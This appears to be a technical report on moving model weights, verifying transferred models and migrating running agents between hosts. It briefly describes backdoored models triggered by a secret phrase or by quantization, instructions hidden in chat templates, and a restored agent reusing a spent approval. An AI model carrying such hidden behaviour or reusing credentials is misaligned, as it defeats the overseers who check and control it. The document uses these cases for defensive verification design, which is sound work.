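Large models run mainly on accelerators, which are separate from the processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own trusted execution environment and exchange encrypted data with the protected program on the processor. With other accelerators, the host can attach the device to the processor's protected area, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not fully secure.

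The design leaves out the connections between accelerators. This is a significant omission because large models usually run on several accelerators, which have to exchange data constantly while they compute an answer.

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system currently encrypts links only between accelerators in the same protected group. The largest such group, the Vera Rubin NVL72, fills one rack. Data sent between racks over an ordinary network does not get this protection, and if a model runs across several machines, a single unprotected one is enough to break the guarantee.

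Cloud companies are still introducing the newer protection. In October 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said it intended to extend NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing across processors, accelerators and the links between them, starting with selected machines. CoreWeave also encrypts traffic on its own long-distance network. This helps protect the weights from outsiders, but if CoreWeave holds the encryption keys, it does little to keep the weights from CoreWeave itself.

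The one-rack limit matters only when a single copy of the model is too large for a protected group. A host that wants to serve more users can run many separate copies, and each can obtain its own key. The example model from the previous sections would just fit on a machine with eight H200 accelerators, but a working service also needs some memory for users' text. A rack has much more memory.

Protection also slows a model down. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which response times rose by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and they consider this one reason most models run without such protection. The slowdown depends on the hardware and the workload, so a sender should measure it on the host's own machines. A slowdown of this size may be hard to accept for a service with millions of users, but it seems minor for a single transfer of valuable weights.

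Li and colleagues report a much lower figure, with their service taking only 0.94 per cent longer than direct use of the model. Both runs took place inside the same protected environment, so the figure measures the delay added by their software and excludes any delay caused by the protection itself.

### When the recipient owns the building

In 2025, several groups of academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to withstand such attacks. NVIDIA's reference design also does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem and refers its users to the research.

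The most serious case is the theft of the key a chip uses to sign its reports. The thief could then sign a report for a machine with no protection. Because the signature would be valid, the authority would send the weight key until someone discovered the theft and revoked the chip's certificate.

Physical attacks matter most when the recipient owns the data centre. An outsider has to get past guards to tamper with a server at a large cloud company, and the company has its own reasons to stop him. A recipient with its own data centre can open a server in private, spend months on it and buy identical machines to practise on. In many transfers, this recipient is the party the sender is worried about.

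RAND recommends trusted execution environments for SL4 and SL5, and requires that they protect against physical attack. Products whose makers exclude such attacks from their security claims cannot meet this requirement on their own. They are still useful against someone who breaks into the host's network from outside, or an employee who has an administrator's password but no access to the machine room. To guard against the recipient, the sender would also need physical measures, such as its own guards and tamper-evident seals, or a building that a third party controls.

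### Scrambling the weights in memory

The accelerator's memory is vulnerable even with all protections switched on. According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware controls which programs may read this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the model too much. Someone who reads the memory chips directly could therefore obtain usable weights.

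CloakLM makes model weights copied from memory harder to use. Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief with a raw copy can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across the memory in small blocks. The serving program keeps a map of the blocks, so it still computes the same answers. CloakLM also fills the connection between processor and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

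Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama 3.1 8B stored in adjoining blocks | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| Share of Qwen 3 14B stored in adjoining blocks | 95.57% | 1.57% |
| Largest model part rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | Less than 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB out of the accelerator | About 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

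CloakLM added little overhead. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for the one with 30 billion. If the delay kept growing in proportion to model size, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would take about 20 extra minutes to start. Once the models were running, CloakLM caused no measured slowdown as long as it rescrambled the memory only about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps of computation.

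The evidence on interception is weaker. The researchers did not have the equipment to intercept traffic between the processor and the accelerator, so they simulated it in software. Without CloakLM, the simulated attacker could rebuild a small image classifier perfectly. With it, the rebuilt classifier's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between its two possible answers. A small classifier is very different from a large language model, and both tests used attacks that depend on an orderly memory layout. An attacker who knows about the scrambling might find another way to reassemble the blocks. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to make theft harder.

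CloakLM also assumes that the operator of the serving machine is honest. A recipient who controls the operating system could read the map and put the weights back in order, so scrambling alone does not protect the weights in a transfer to an untrusted host. It could still be useful in combination with a trusted execution environment. The environment would hide the map from the recipient, and the scrambling would make a raw copy of the accelerator's memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues present the two methods as complementary but did not combine them in their experiments.

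### Dependence on the chip maker

The authority accepts an attestation because its signature leads back to a certificate from the chip maker. If someone stole the maker's signing keys, or a government forced the maker to sign false certificates, the authority could not tell. A machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA accelerators depends on both companies, because a flaw in either product can expose the weights.

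An attacker could also plant a flaw during manufacture, or replace parts before the machine reaches the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count both among the risks that users of confidential computing inherit from their suppliers. A sender that buys the machines itself and delivers them with the weights can at least control what happens to them between the manufacturer and the data centre.

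The makers also have to keep the protection up to date after the sale. They publish fixes and revoke the certificates of chips they know are compromised, and the authority needs this information whenever it decides whether to release a key. An authority inside an air-gapped network gets a new revocation list only when somebody brings it in, and until then it may keep sending keys to a compromised chip.

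## Checking that the transferred model is the same model

Once the new host has decrypted the weights and started the program, both sides will want to know whether it is running the model the developer sent. This could mean that the files are identical, that the model gives the same answers, or that it is as safe as before. The hashes in the signed manifest can show whether the files are identical, but not whether the answers or safety are unchanged, because a model's answers also depend on the serving stack and its safety depends partly on safeguards outside the weights.

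The realistic standard is behavioural equivalence, which means that the answers from both deployments follow the same statistical distribution, within a tolerance agreed in advance. The two sides can't demand the same text every time, because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so even one machine will answer the same question in different ways.

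### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. A computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1, but gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its numerical routines arrange the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The answer to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. The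 model still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The lab then replaced the routines with versions that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds for work that the usual ones finished in 26. They also guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. A host with a different type of chip may round differently, so testers cannot rely on an exact match in many transfers.

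Reduced precision, or quantization, usually causes larger differences. A host that is short of memory may store each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen. If it saves the smaller model as a new file, the hash changes even though the host has done nothing dishonest. If the serving software reduces the precision while loading the original file, the file's hash still matches but the parameters in use are different. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this "verifiability gap" between signed weights and the quantized model in operation.

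The code around the model can change its answers too. Sampling code picks a token from the calculated probabilities, and a chat template turns a conversation into one text with markers for each speaker. Faults in both have caused problems.

### Three faults on Anthropic's own servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025.

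The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. The second was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

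The third fault involved both precision and sampling. Claude calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

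Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its benchmark scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A developer with full access to its own model needed weeks to find these faults, so a new host that runs a few benchmarks on the day of delivery could easily overlook similar ones.

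### Kimi K2 on other companies' machines

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies sell access to copies they run themselves. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a copy can perform even with the right weights. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls (structured requests to use an outside program such as a search engine). The same model on an unmodified installation of vLLM produced 218.

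The cause was how vLLM handled the text going into and out of the model. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying to it. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template inserted the code for that list into the conversation. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels did not quite follow the official format.

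After repairs to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the account gives both 1,007 and 971). Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a separate program called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time. Some of the reliability that customers attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from software outside the published model. A developer planning a transfer has to find out which of its model's qualities depend on such software.

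Moonshot's first test for outside hosts, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends each host the same prompts and compares its tool calls with those of the official service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from 15 November 2025, in which the official service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster Turbo version made 1,984 and the outside host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. The difference of 26 between Moonshot's two services gives some idea of the normal variation. Fireworks made 255 fewer calls than the official service, which is well outside that variation.

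These comparisons also help Moonshot AI's business, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the official service as giving better results than its competitors. However, anyone can rerun most of the tests, and the independent debugging on vLLM supports the general point.

With a later model, Kimi K2.6, Moonshot published a broader set of six checks, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes:

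| Check | What it is meant to catch | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings test | Sampling settings that the host ignores or changes | Must pass completely |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, within five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers, including damage from reduced precision | 98.4 |
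| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Compared with the official service |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks | Not listed |

The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. The settings test comes first because Moonshot AI traced a significant share of the complaints about poor scores to wrong sampling settings.

### A two-sample test, step by step

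Benchmarks count right answers, but two deployments can have the same score and still write quite differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a more general approach, which compares the text itself and needs no answer key. For a transfer, it would work like this:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, for example 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. Both hosts answer every prompt about ten times, with the same sampling settings.
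3. The tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token.
4. The tester averages these counts for pairs from the old host, for pairs from the new host, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each.
5. The tester adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. The result estimates the distance between the two hosts.
6. The tester shuffles all the answers between the hosts at random, many times, and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the hosts differ.

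Suppose two answers from the old host agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, two from the new host agree at 32, and pairs with one answer from each host agree at 25. The distance is 30 + 32 − 2 × 25 = 12. If the hosts behaved the same, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others, and the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the hosts shows how far from zero the distance can get by chance.

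Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately altered, for example by reducing precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. They then used the method on 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. Some of these were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

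In experiments with smaller models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same test detected reduced precision less than 20 per cent of the time and often only about 5 per cent, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software. Because the two papers disagree sharply about how well the test detects reduced precision, a developer should first try it on a deliberately altered copy. The second objection applies to any test for exact equality. With enough samples, such a test would probably reject almost every pair of real deployments because their rounding differs slightly, so a useful test needs a tolerance.

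### Comparing token by token

A developer that takes part in a transfer can demand more from the new host than an ordinary customer can, including a record of the random numbers used in sampling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a much more sensitive test on this. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to the score of each candidate and taking the highest total:

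total for token *i* = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number. A seed, the starting value of the random number generator, determines all the gᵢ. If both hosts use the same seed, they should pick the same token unless their scores differ.

The tester runs the new host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the trusted copy would have picked at each position. If the new host picked the same token, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the difference between the trusted copy's scores for the two tokens. If those scores are 8.30 for its own token and 8.28 for the new host's, the gap is 0.02, which looks like rounding error. A gap of 3 would suggest a fault. The tester then averages the gaps over many tokens.

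The trusted copy reads the new host's tokens instead of writing its own answer, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that a tiny numerical error can change a single token and therefore the text that follows. It measures the distance from an ideal full-precision calculation, on the reasoning that rounding errors from the correct model form a stable pattern, while deviations caused by a substituted model do not.

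Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest hosts. Their test separated 4-bit copies from honest ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens, about a page of text. The test needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, reduced precision in the KV cache, which holds the values a model keeps in memory for text it has already processed.

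They set the tolerance by running the model on several setups that they considered acceptable, including different NVIDIA chips, and measuring the differences between them. A wider range of acceptable setups makes small faults harder to detect. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the basic version of the test could reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on matching hardware, but not when the range included two types of chip. One common serving program differed from the others about as much as a copy with a reduced-precision cache did, so the researchers left it out of the acceptable range. They note that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

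The test has only been tried on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. It also needs a trusted copy, so a developer that intends to delete its original should finish testing first. If the host shares only the model's text output, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a weaker test that uses single-token answers. For example, models asked to pick a random number tend to pick certain numbers more often, and these vary from model to model.

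### How many questions an accuracy test needs

The host also wants to know whether the model still gives correct answers. Suppose the original gets 80 per cent of the questions on a test right, and the two sides want to notice a fall to 78 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. If each host answers its own random set of questions, the usual formula for the number of questions per host is

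n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.78, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

A common shortcut uses 0.16 for both hosts and gives about 6,300 questions. Many benchmarks have fewer questions than either figure. With 500 questions per host, the test would detect the fall only about one time in eight.

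The number is so large partly because one host may happen to get harder questions. If both hosts answer the same questions, this source of chance disappears, and only the questions on which exactly one host is right affect the comparison. If *d* is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

n = 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the old host alone is right on 4 per cent of the questions and the new host alone on 2 per cent. Then *d* is 6 per cent and about 1,170 questions are enough. The size of this reduction depends on how similar the two hosts' answers are. If they were unrelated, *d* would be 33 per cent and the formula would give 6,500 again. Using a low temperature or a shared seed keeps *d* small.

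The host should have to show that any loss is smaller than the agreed limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a test with very few questions almost never finds one. In the example, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With a limit of 2 points, the new host passes if its score is less than 0.6 points below the old one. A perfect copy would pass about 80 per cent of the time, so the two sides may want more questions to avoid rejecting a good copy.

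Even a large test of this kind can miss rare faults. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so it could have lowered a score by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### Linking a reduced copy to the original

If the host needs a reduced-precision version of the model, that version's files will not match the developer's hashes. The developer can make and sign that version itself, but outsiders then have to trust that the developer converted the right model. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), a trusted execution environment does the conversion instead.

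The developer checks the protected machine's attestation and then sends the machine the encrypted model, much as in a key release. Inside protected memory, the machine reduces the model's precision and computes a hash of each version. It returns the smaller version encrypted and publishes a signed statement containing both hashes. Anyone can then verify, without seeing either set of weights, that a file with the second hash came from the file with the first.

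The same kind of machine can run a safety test. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and an auditor sends in encrypted test questions and the program that marks the answers. The machine publishes only the overall result and the hashes of the model and the test. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them.

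Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with the 16-bit version on an ordinary accelerator:

| Measurement | 4-bit, protected processor | 16-bit, accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge (MMLU) | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

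Most of the overhead comes from using a processor without accelerators, and newer protected accelerators should reduce it. The accuracy figures reflect other differences besides the change in precision. The two setups had different limits on text length, and the smaller model often answered in a format that the marking program could not read.

The result on toxic answers is very weak evidence about safety. With 500 prompts, 2.4 and 2.6 per cent are about 12 and 13 answers. Two other runs of the same 4-bit model gave 2.0 and 1.7 per cent, so chance alone produced larger differences than the change in precision did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the prompts were attempts to get around the model's safety training, which is the kind of request that matters most here.

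Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the small version and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. This seems risky for a safety decision, because the two versions differ in accuracy and evidence on misuse is lacking. The auditor should test the version that the host will run.

### An acceptance test

The two sides should agree on the tests and the limits before delivery, when neither knows the results. A reasonable acceptance test would include the following checks:

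| Check | Method | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Recompute the hashes, including those of the tokenizer and chat template | All match, or an attestation covers the conversion |
| Input | Send sample conversations to both hosts and compare the numbered tokens that reach the model | Identical |
| Reference outputs | Run several thousand of the new host's tokens through the developer's copy, with shared seeds | Average gap within the range of the developer's own machines |
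| Ability | Give both hosts the same questions, including long tasks and tool calls | Any loss smaller than the agreed limit |
| Misuse, safeguards off | Send harmful requests directly to the model | No more harmful answers than the original gives, within the agreed limit |
| Misuse, safeguards on | Send the same requests, and some harmless ones, through the complete system | Blocks, records and alerts work as on the old host |

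The input check takes little effort and would have exposed the template faults in Kimi K2 immediately. If the host has no outside connection, the developer can deliver its reference outputs on the same drives as the weights, and the host's staff can make the comparison on site.

The misuse tests need to be run with the safeguards both on and off, because a working classifier can hide damage to the model. Suppose the original model answers 5 per cent of harmful requests and a separate classifier stops nine out of ten of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of such requests. If the transferred model answers 20 per cent, users still receive harmful answers to only 2 per cent. In a test with 200 requests, harmful answers would rise from 1 to 4, which could easily be chance. With the safeguards off, they would rise from 10 to 40, which is much harder to attribute to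 chance.

Testers should run the tests without safeguards first, on a quarantined machine that no ordinary user can reach. They then switch the safeguards on, repeat the tests and leave the system in that state. This order reduces the risk that someone forgets to turn a classifier back on.

The developer must supply the reference outputs and the host must give access to its machines, but neither should judge the misuse tests alone. The developer may want to be paid and the host may want to start work, so both have a reason to accept a poor result. An independent tester could write the questions and keep them secret until the test, ideally on protected hardware of the kind used for attestable audits.

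A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 test requests could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. After the test, a dishonest host could also switch to a cheaper model, and an honest host could introduce a fault with its next software update, as Anthropic did. The parties should therefore repeat a short version of the test after every change and at random times in between.

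Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to use it. Comparing the copy with the original doesn't help if the original has the same hidden behaviour. Research cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* describes two further variants. In one, the harmful behaviour appears only after somebody reduces the model's precision, which is another reason to test the version in use. In the other, the attacker leaves the weights untouched and hides instructions in the chat template. A signature that covers the template catches only changes made after signing. If the host discovers such behaviour months later, the two sides may disagree about who put it there (discussed in the section on control after the transfer).

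## Moving a system while it is running

A new host that has passed its acceptance test can start serving new users immediately, but the old host may still be in the middle of conversations, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account) may be halfway through a job. The simplest solution is to send all new requests to the new host and let the old one finish its current work. This works well when requests last seconds or minutes. If agents run for days, or users expect to resume a conversation months later, the two sides have to move the state of the running system as well as the weights.

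### What a running system holds

| Part of the state | What it contains | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The system prompt and the text so far, as token numbers | Copy |
| KV cache | Intermediate values for every token so far | Copy, or recompute from the tokens |
| Sampling state | Settings such as temperature, and the position of the random number generator | Copy the settings; copy the position only if the answer has to continue exactly |
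| Agent memory | Notes, past conversations and indexes for searching them | Copy the text; recompute the indexes if necessary |
| Files | Documents, code and databases the agent is working on | Copy |
| Open tasks | Steps completed, steps pending and approvals received | Copy, after checking them against outside records |
| Credentials | Passwords, access tokens and keys for tools and accounts | Issue afresh |

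Credentials are short strings and would be the easiest part to copy, but both hosts could then act under the same identity. The conversation should be sent as token IDs because re-tokenizing the text does not always reproduce the model's original tokens.

### The size of the KV cache

For each token, every layer of a typical language model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, which the model uses to find relevant earlier text. Each layer does this in several parallel "heads". The size of the cache is

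bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Its key-value cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token, the top of the range that *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) calculates for several current models. The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, is 32.8 GB. Sending it takes 2.6 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 26 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gets 41.9 GB for 128,000 tokens with the same formula, on an earlier Llama model of the same size.

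Other designs need much less. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to 70 KB per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The formula can also give the wrong size if every layer is counted. *Minima-KV* (2026) explains that only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers keep a growing cache, so entering 64 would give a figure four times too high. That figure would still omit the fixed-size state that the other 48 layers keep for each conversation, which also has to move.

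### Sending the cache or the text

Stored as four-byte numbers, the same 100,000 tokens take 0.4 MB, about 80,000 times less than the cache. The new host can rebuild the cache by running these tokens through the model. This is much faster than generating new text, because the model can process many existing tokens in parallel. *ServerlessLLM* (2024), a system for starting models quickly on shared servers, relies on an estimate that recomputing the cache for 1,000 tokens takes as long as generating about 100.

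Copying the cache is faster than recomputing it if

network speed (bytes per second) > cache bytes per token × tokens recomputed per second

*Pallas* (Ding, Liu and Xu, 2026) compared copying the cache with recomputing it for Qwen3-32B over a 300 Mbit/s link, the kind that might connect two mobile phone masts. For about 4,000 tokens, copying took 29 seconds and recomputing took 2.1 seconds. This model's cache takes 262,144 bytes per token, and the new host recomputed about 1,900 tokens per second, so copying would have been faster only above about 4 Gbit/s. Networks inside data centres usually exceed that speed, but a connection between two organisations may not. Copying becomes somewhat more favourable for very long texts, because recomputing requires the model to compare each token with all the earlier ones.

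A third option is to send the activations from which each layer calculates its keys and values. *Efficient KV Cache Migration for Geo-Distributed LLM Inference in Collaborative Edge Computing* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends activations for some layers and the finished cache for the rest, which reduced migration time by up to 45 per cent. The paper's calculation assumes that activations are half the size of the cache. In Llama 3.3 70B they are four times as large, with 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for the keys and values combined, so the method would increase traffic for that model.

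The answer may continue differently on the new host whether the host restores a copied cache or recomputes it from the tokens. Kfir and Kfir show that the restored and recomputed caches are identical under ideal arithmetic if the weights, the complete token sequence and the position numbering are the same. On real machines, the rounding differences covered in the previous section remain. A copied cache preserves the old host's calculations, but the new host's hardware still computes the next token. If the new host runs a different version of the model, such as one with reduced precision, the old cache is no longer valid and the host has to compute a new one from the tokens.

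### Live migration of requests

Live migration shortens the interruption by copying most of the model's cache while the old host is still generating. This works because the model adds to its cache but never changes earlier entries. In *Llumnix* (2024), an early system of this kind, the old host copies the existing cache, then the entries added during that copy, and pauses only for the last few. In tests between two machines on one cloud network, the pause was about 20 to 30 milliseconds regardless of the length of the text. By comparison, recomputing 8,000 tokens with LLaMA-30B, the larger of the two test models, interrupted the answer for 3.5 seconds.

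Before each stage of a Llumnix migration, the old host sends the new one a request to reserve memory. If the new host has too little memory or fails, the old host cancels the move and continues generating the answer. If the old host fails, the answer is lost. The new host takes over only after the old one has released its part of the cache and sent a final message.

ServerlessLLM sends tokens instead of the cache. While the new host recomputes the cache for 1,000 tokens, the old host generates about 100 more. While the new host processes those, the old host generates about 10. When the gap is small enough, the old host stops and sends the remaining tokens. If the answer ends before the new host catches up, the system cancels the move.

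Ding and colleagues combine the two approaches for people who move between phone masts during a conversation. The new host recomputes the cache for the older text while the old host sends the newest part. In repeated moves with Llama 3 8B, the average interruption was 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.84 seconds for recomputing everything after the switch and 19.6 seconds for copying everything. Their system has to predict which mast a phone will use next, and a wrong guess wastes the preparation. A planned transfer doesn't need this prediction, because both sides know the destination and can choose the time.

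These results come from models of up to about 32 billion parameters, on machines that one team controlled. A transfer between two organisations would also need compatible serving software and an encrypted connection. For ordinary chat, they would probably do better to let the old host finish its answers and then send the stored conversations as tokens.

### Snapshots of programs and protected machines

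A more general method is to freeze a program, save its entire memory and load it elsewhere. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool that does this for programs running on accelerators, saving the state of both the processor and the accelerator. The tool requires nothing specific to language models. Its developers tested it on training runs of Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 that each used a single accelerator.

During a move, the program stays frozen until the new machine has loaded the snapshot. ServerlessLLM rejects this kind of method because making and sending a snapshot typically took tens of seconds or even minutes. Large models would take longer. If the 1.1 TB of memory on a machine with eight H200 accelerators is nearly full, sending its contents at 10 Gbit/s takes about 15 minutes, and most of that data is weights the new host may already have. The snapshot also contains those weights in readable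 form unless someone encrypts it.

According to *Foundry* (2026), operators cannot apply the checkpoint function in NVIDIA's driver directly to models that run on several accelerators, because it does not support the shared memory that separate processes use to exchange data. Other tools record a program's instructions to the accelerator and replay them on the new machine.

Cloud operators routinely move ordinary virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) by copying their memory while they run. They can't do this alone with a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, because they see its memory only in encrypted form. The protection software at each end has to verify the other machine and agree on a key for encrypting the memory in transit. The move then includes everything inside the protected area, from conversations to credentials. The virtual machine's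 pause during the move can be long if it uses an accelerator. Operators usually shorten the pause by tracking which parts of memory have changed and copying only those again, but in 2024 ServerlessLLM found no support for this on virtual machines with accelerators.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) also points out that protecting one component of an agent does not protect the rest, such as its external storage and tools. For most transfers, it is better to start a fresh protected machine at the destination, check its attestation and send it only the conversations, memory, files and tasks. This leaves the old credentials behind and moves far less data.

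### What an agent's snapshot leaves out

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what five agent systems save. LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the task's progress, but not the agent's files. Hermes and Cline save project files, though Hermes skips any file over 10 MB. E2B saves the files and memory of an entire isolated machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes another system that can undo an agent's changes to its files, but only in the folders it tracks.

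Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems and restored a random checkpoint from each run. In 67 per cent of the 1,735 runs, some internal state that the task needed was missing from the checkpoint and came back in a different version. This never happened with E2B, which takes a snapshot of the complete machine, so that method is the safest choice for internal state. A planned transfer should do better because the two sides can stop the agent first and choose when to take the snapshot.

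Restoring a snapshot of an agent does not restore the outside world. If the agent has sent an email since the snapshot, restoring it makes it forget the email, but the recipient still has it. The agent's notes can also change meaning in a move. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in saved states that depended on outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "this environment" 87 times. On the new host, both refer to something else. The old host should replace such expressions with dates and names before the transfer.

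### A safe order for moving an agent

1. The old host blocks new actions. It does this in the software between the model and its tools, because the model might not follow an instruction to stop.
2. Staff finish or roll back every open action. They ask each outside service what has happened, for example whether the bank has already made a payment.
3. The old host takes a snapshot of the conversation, memory, files, open tasks and log of completed actions, all at the same moment and without credentials.
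4. The outside services revoke the old credentials, and staff check that a request using them fails.
5. The new host restores the snapshot with the tools still switched off. Staff compare its files, database values and hashes with the old host's records.
6. The services issue new credentials, which cover only the tasks the agent has to continue.
7. Staff confirm that only the new copy can act, and then switch on its tools.

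The check in step 5 resembles the procedure in *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from errors. In that test, the model may act only after the restored tool outputs, database values and hashes match the records.

Revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones leaves a short time when neither copy can act. In the reverse order, both could act at once, which is usually more harmful than a short delay. If the restoration fails, the old host should receive new credentials, so that the revoked ones never become valid again.

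Revocation works only if the outside service checks for it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point where it still held a single-use approval that it had already used. When the service checked only the approval's digital signature, the agent could reuse the approval in both trials. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from how the checks work, since a signature stays valid after use. If a service can't revoke a credential, staff should wait for it to expire before starting step 6.

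### Two live copies and one payment

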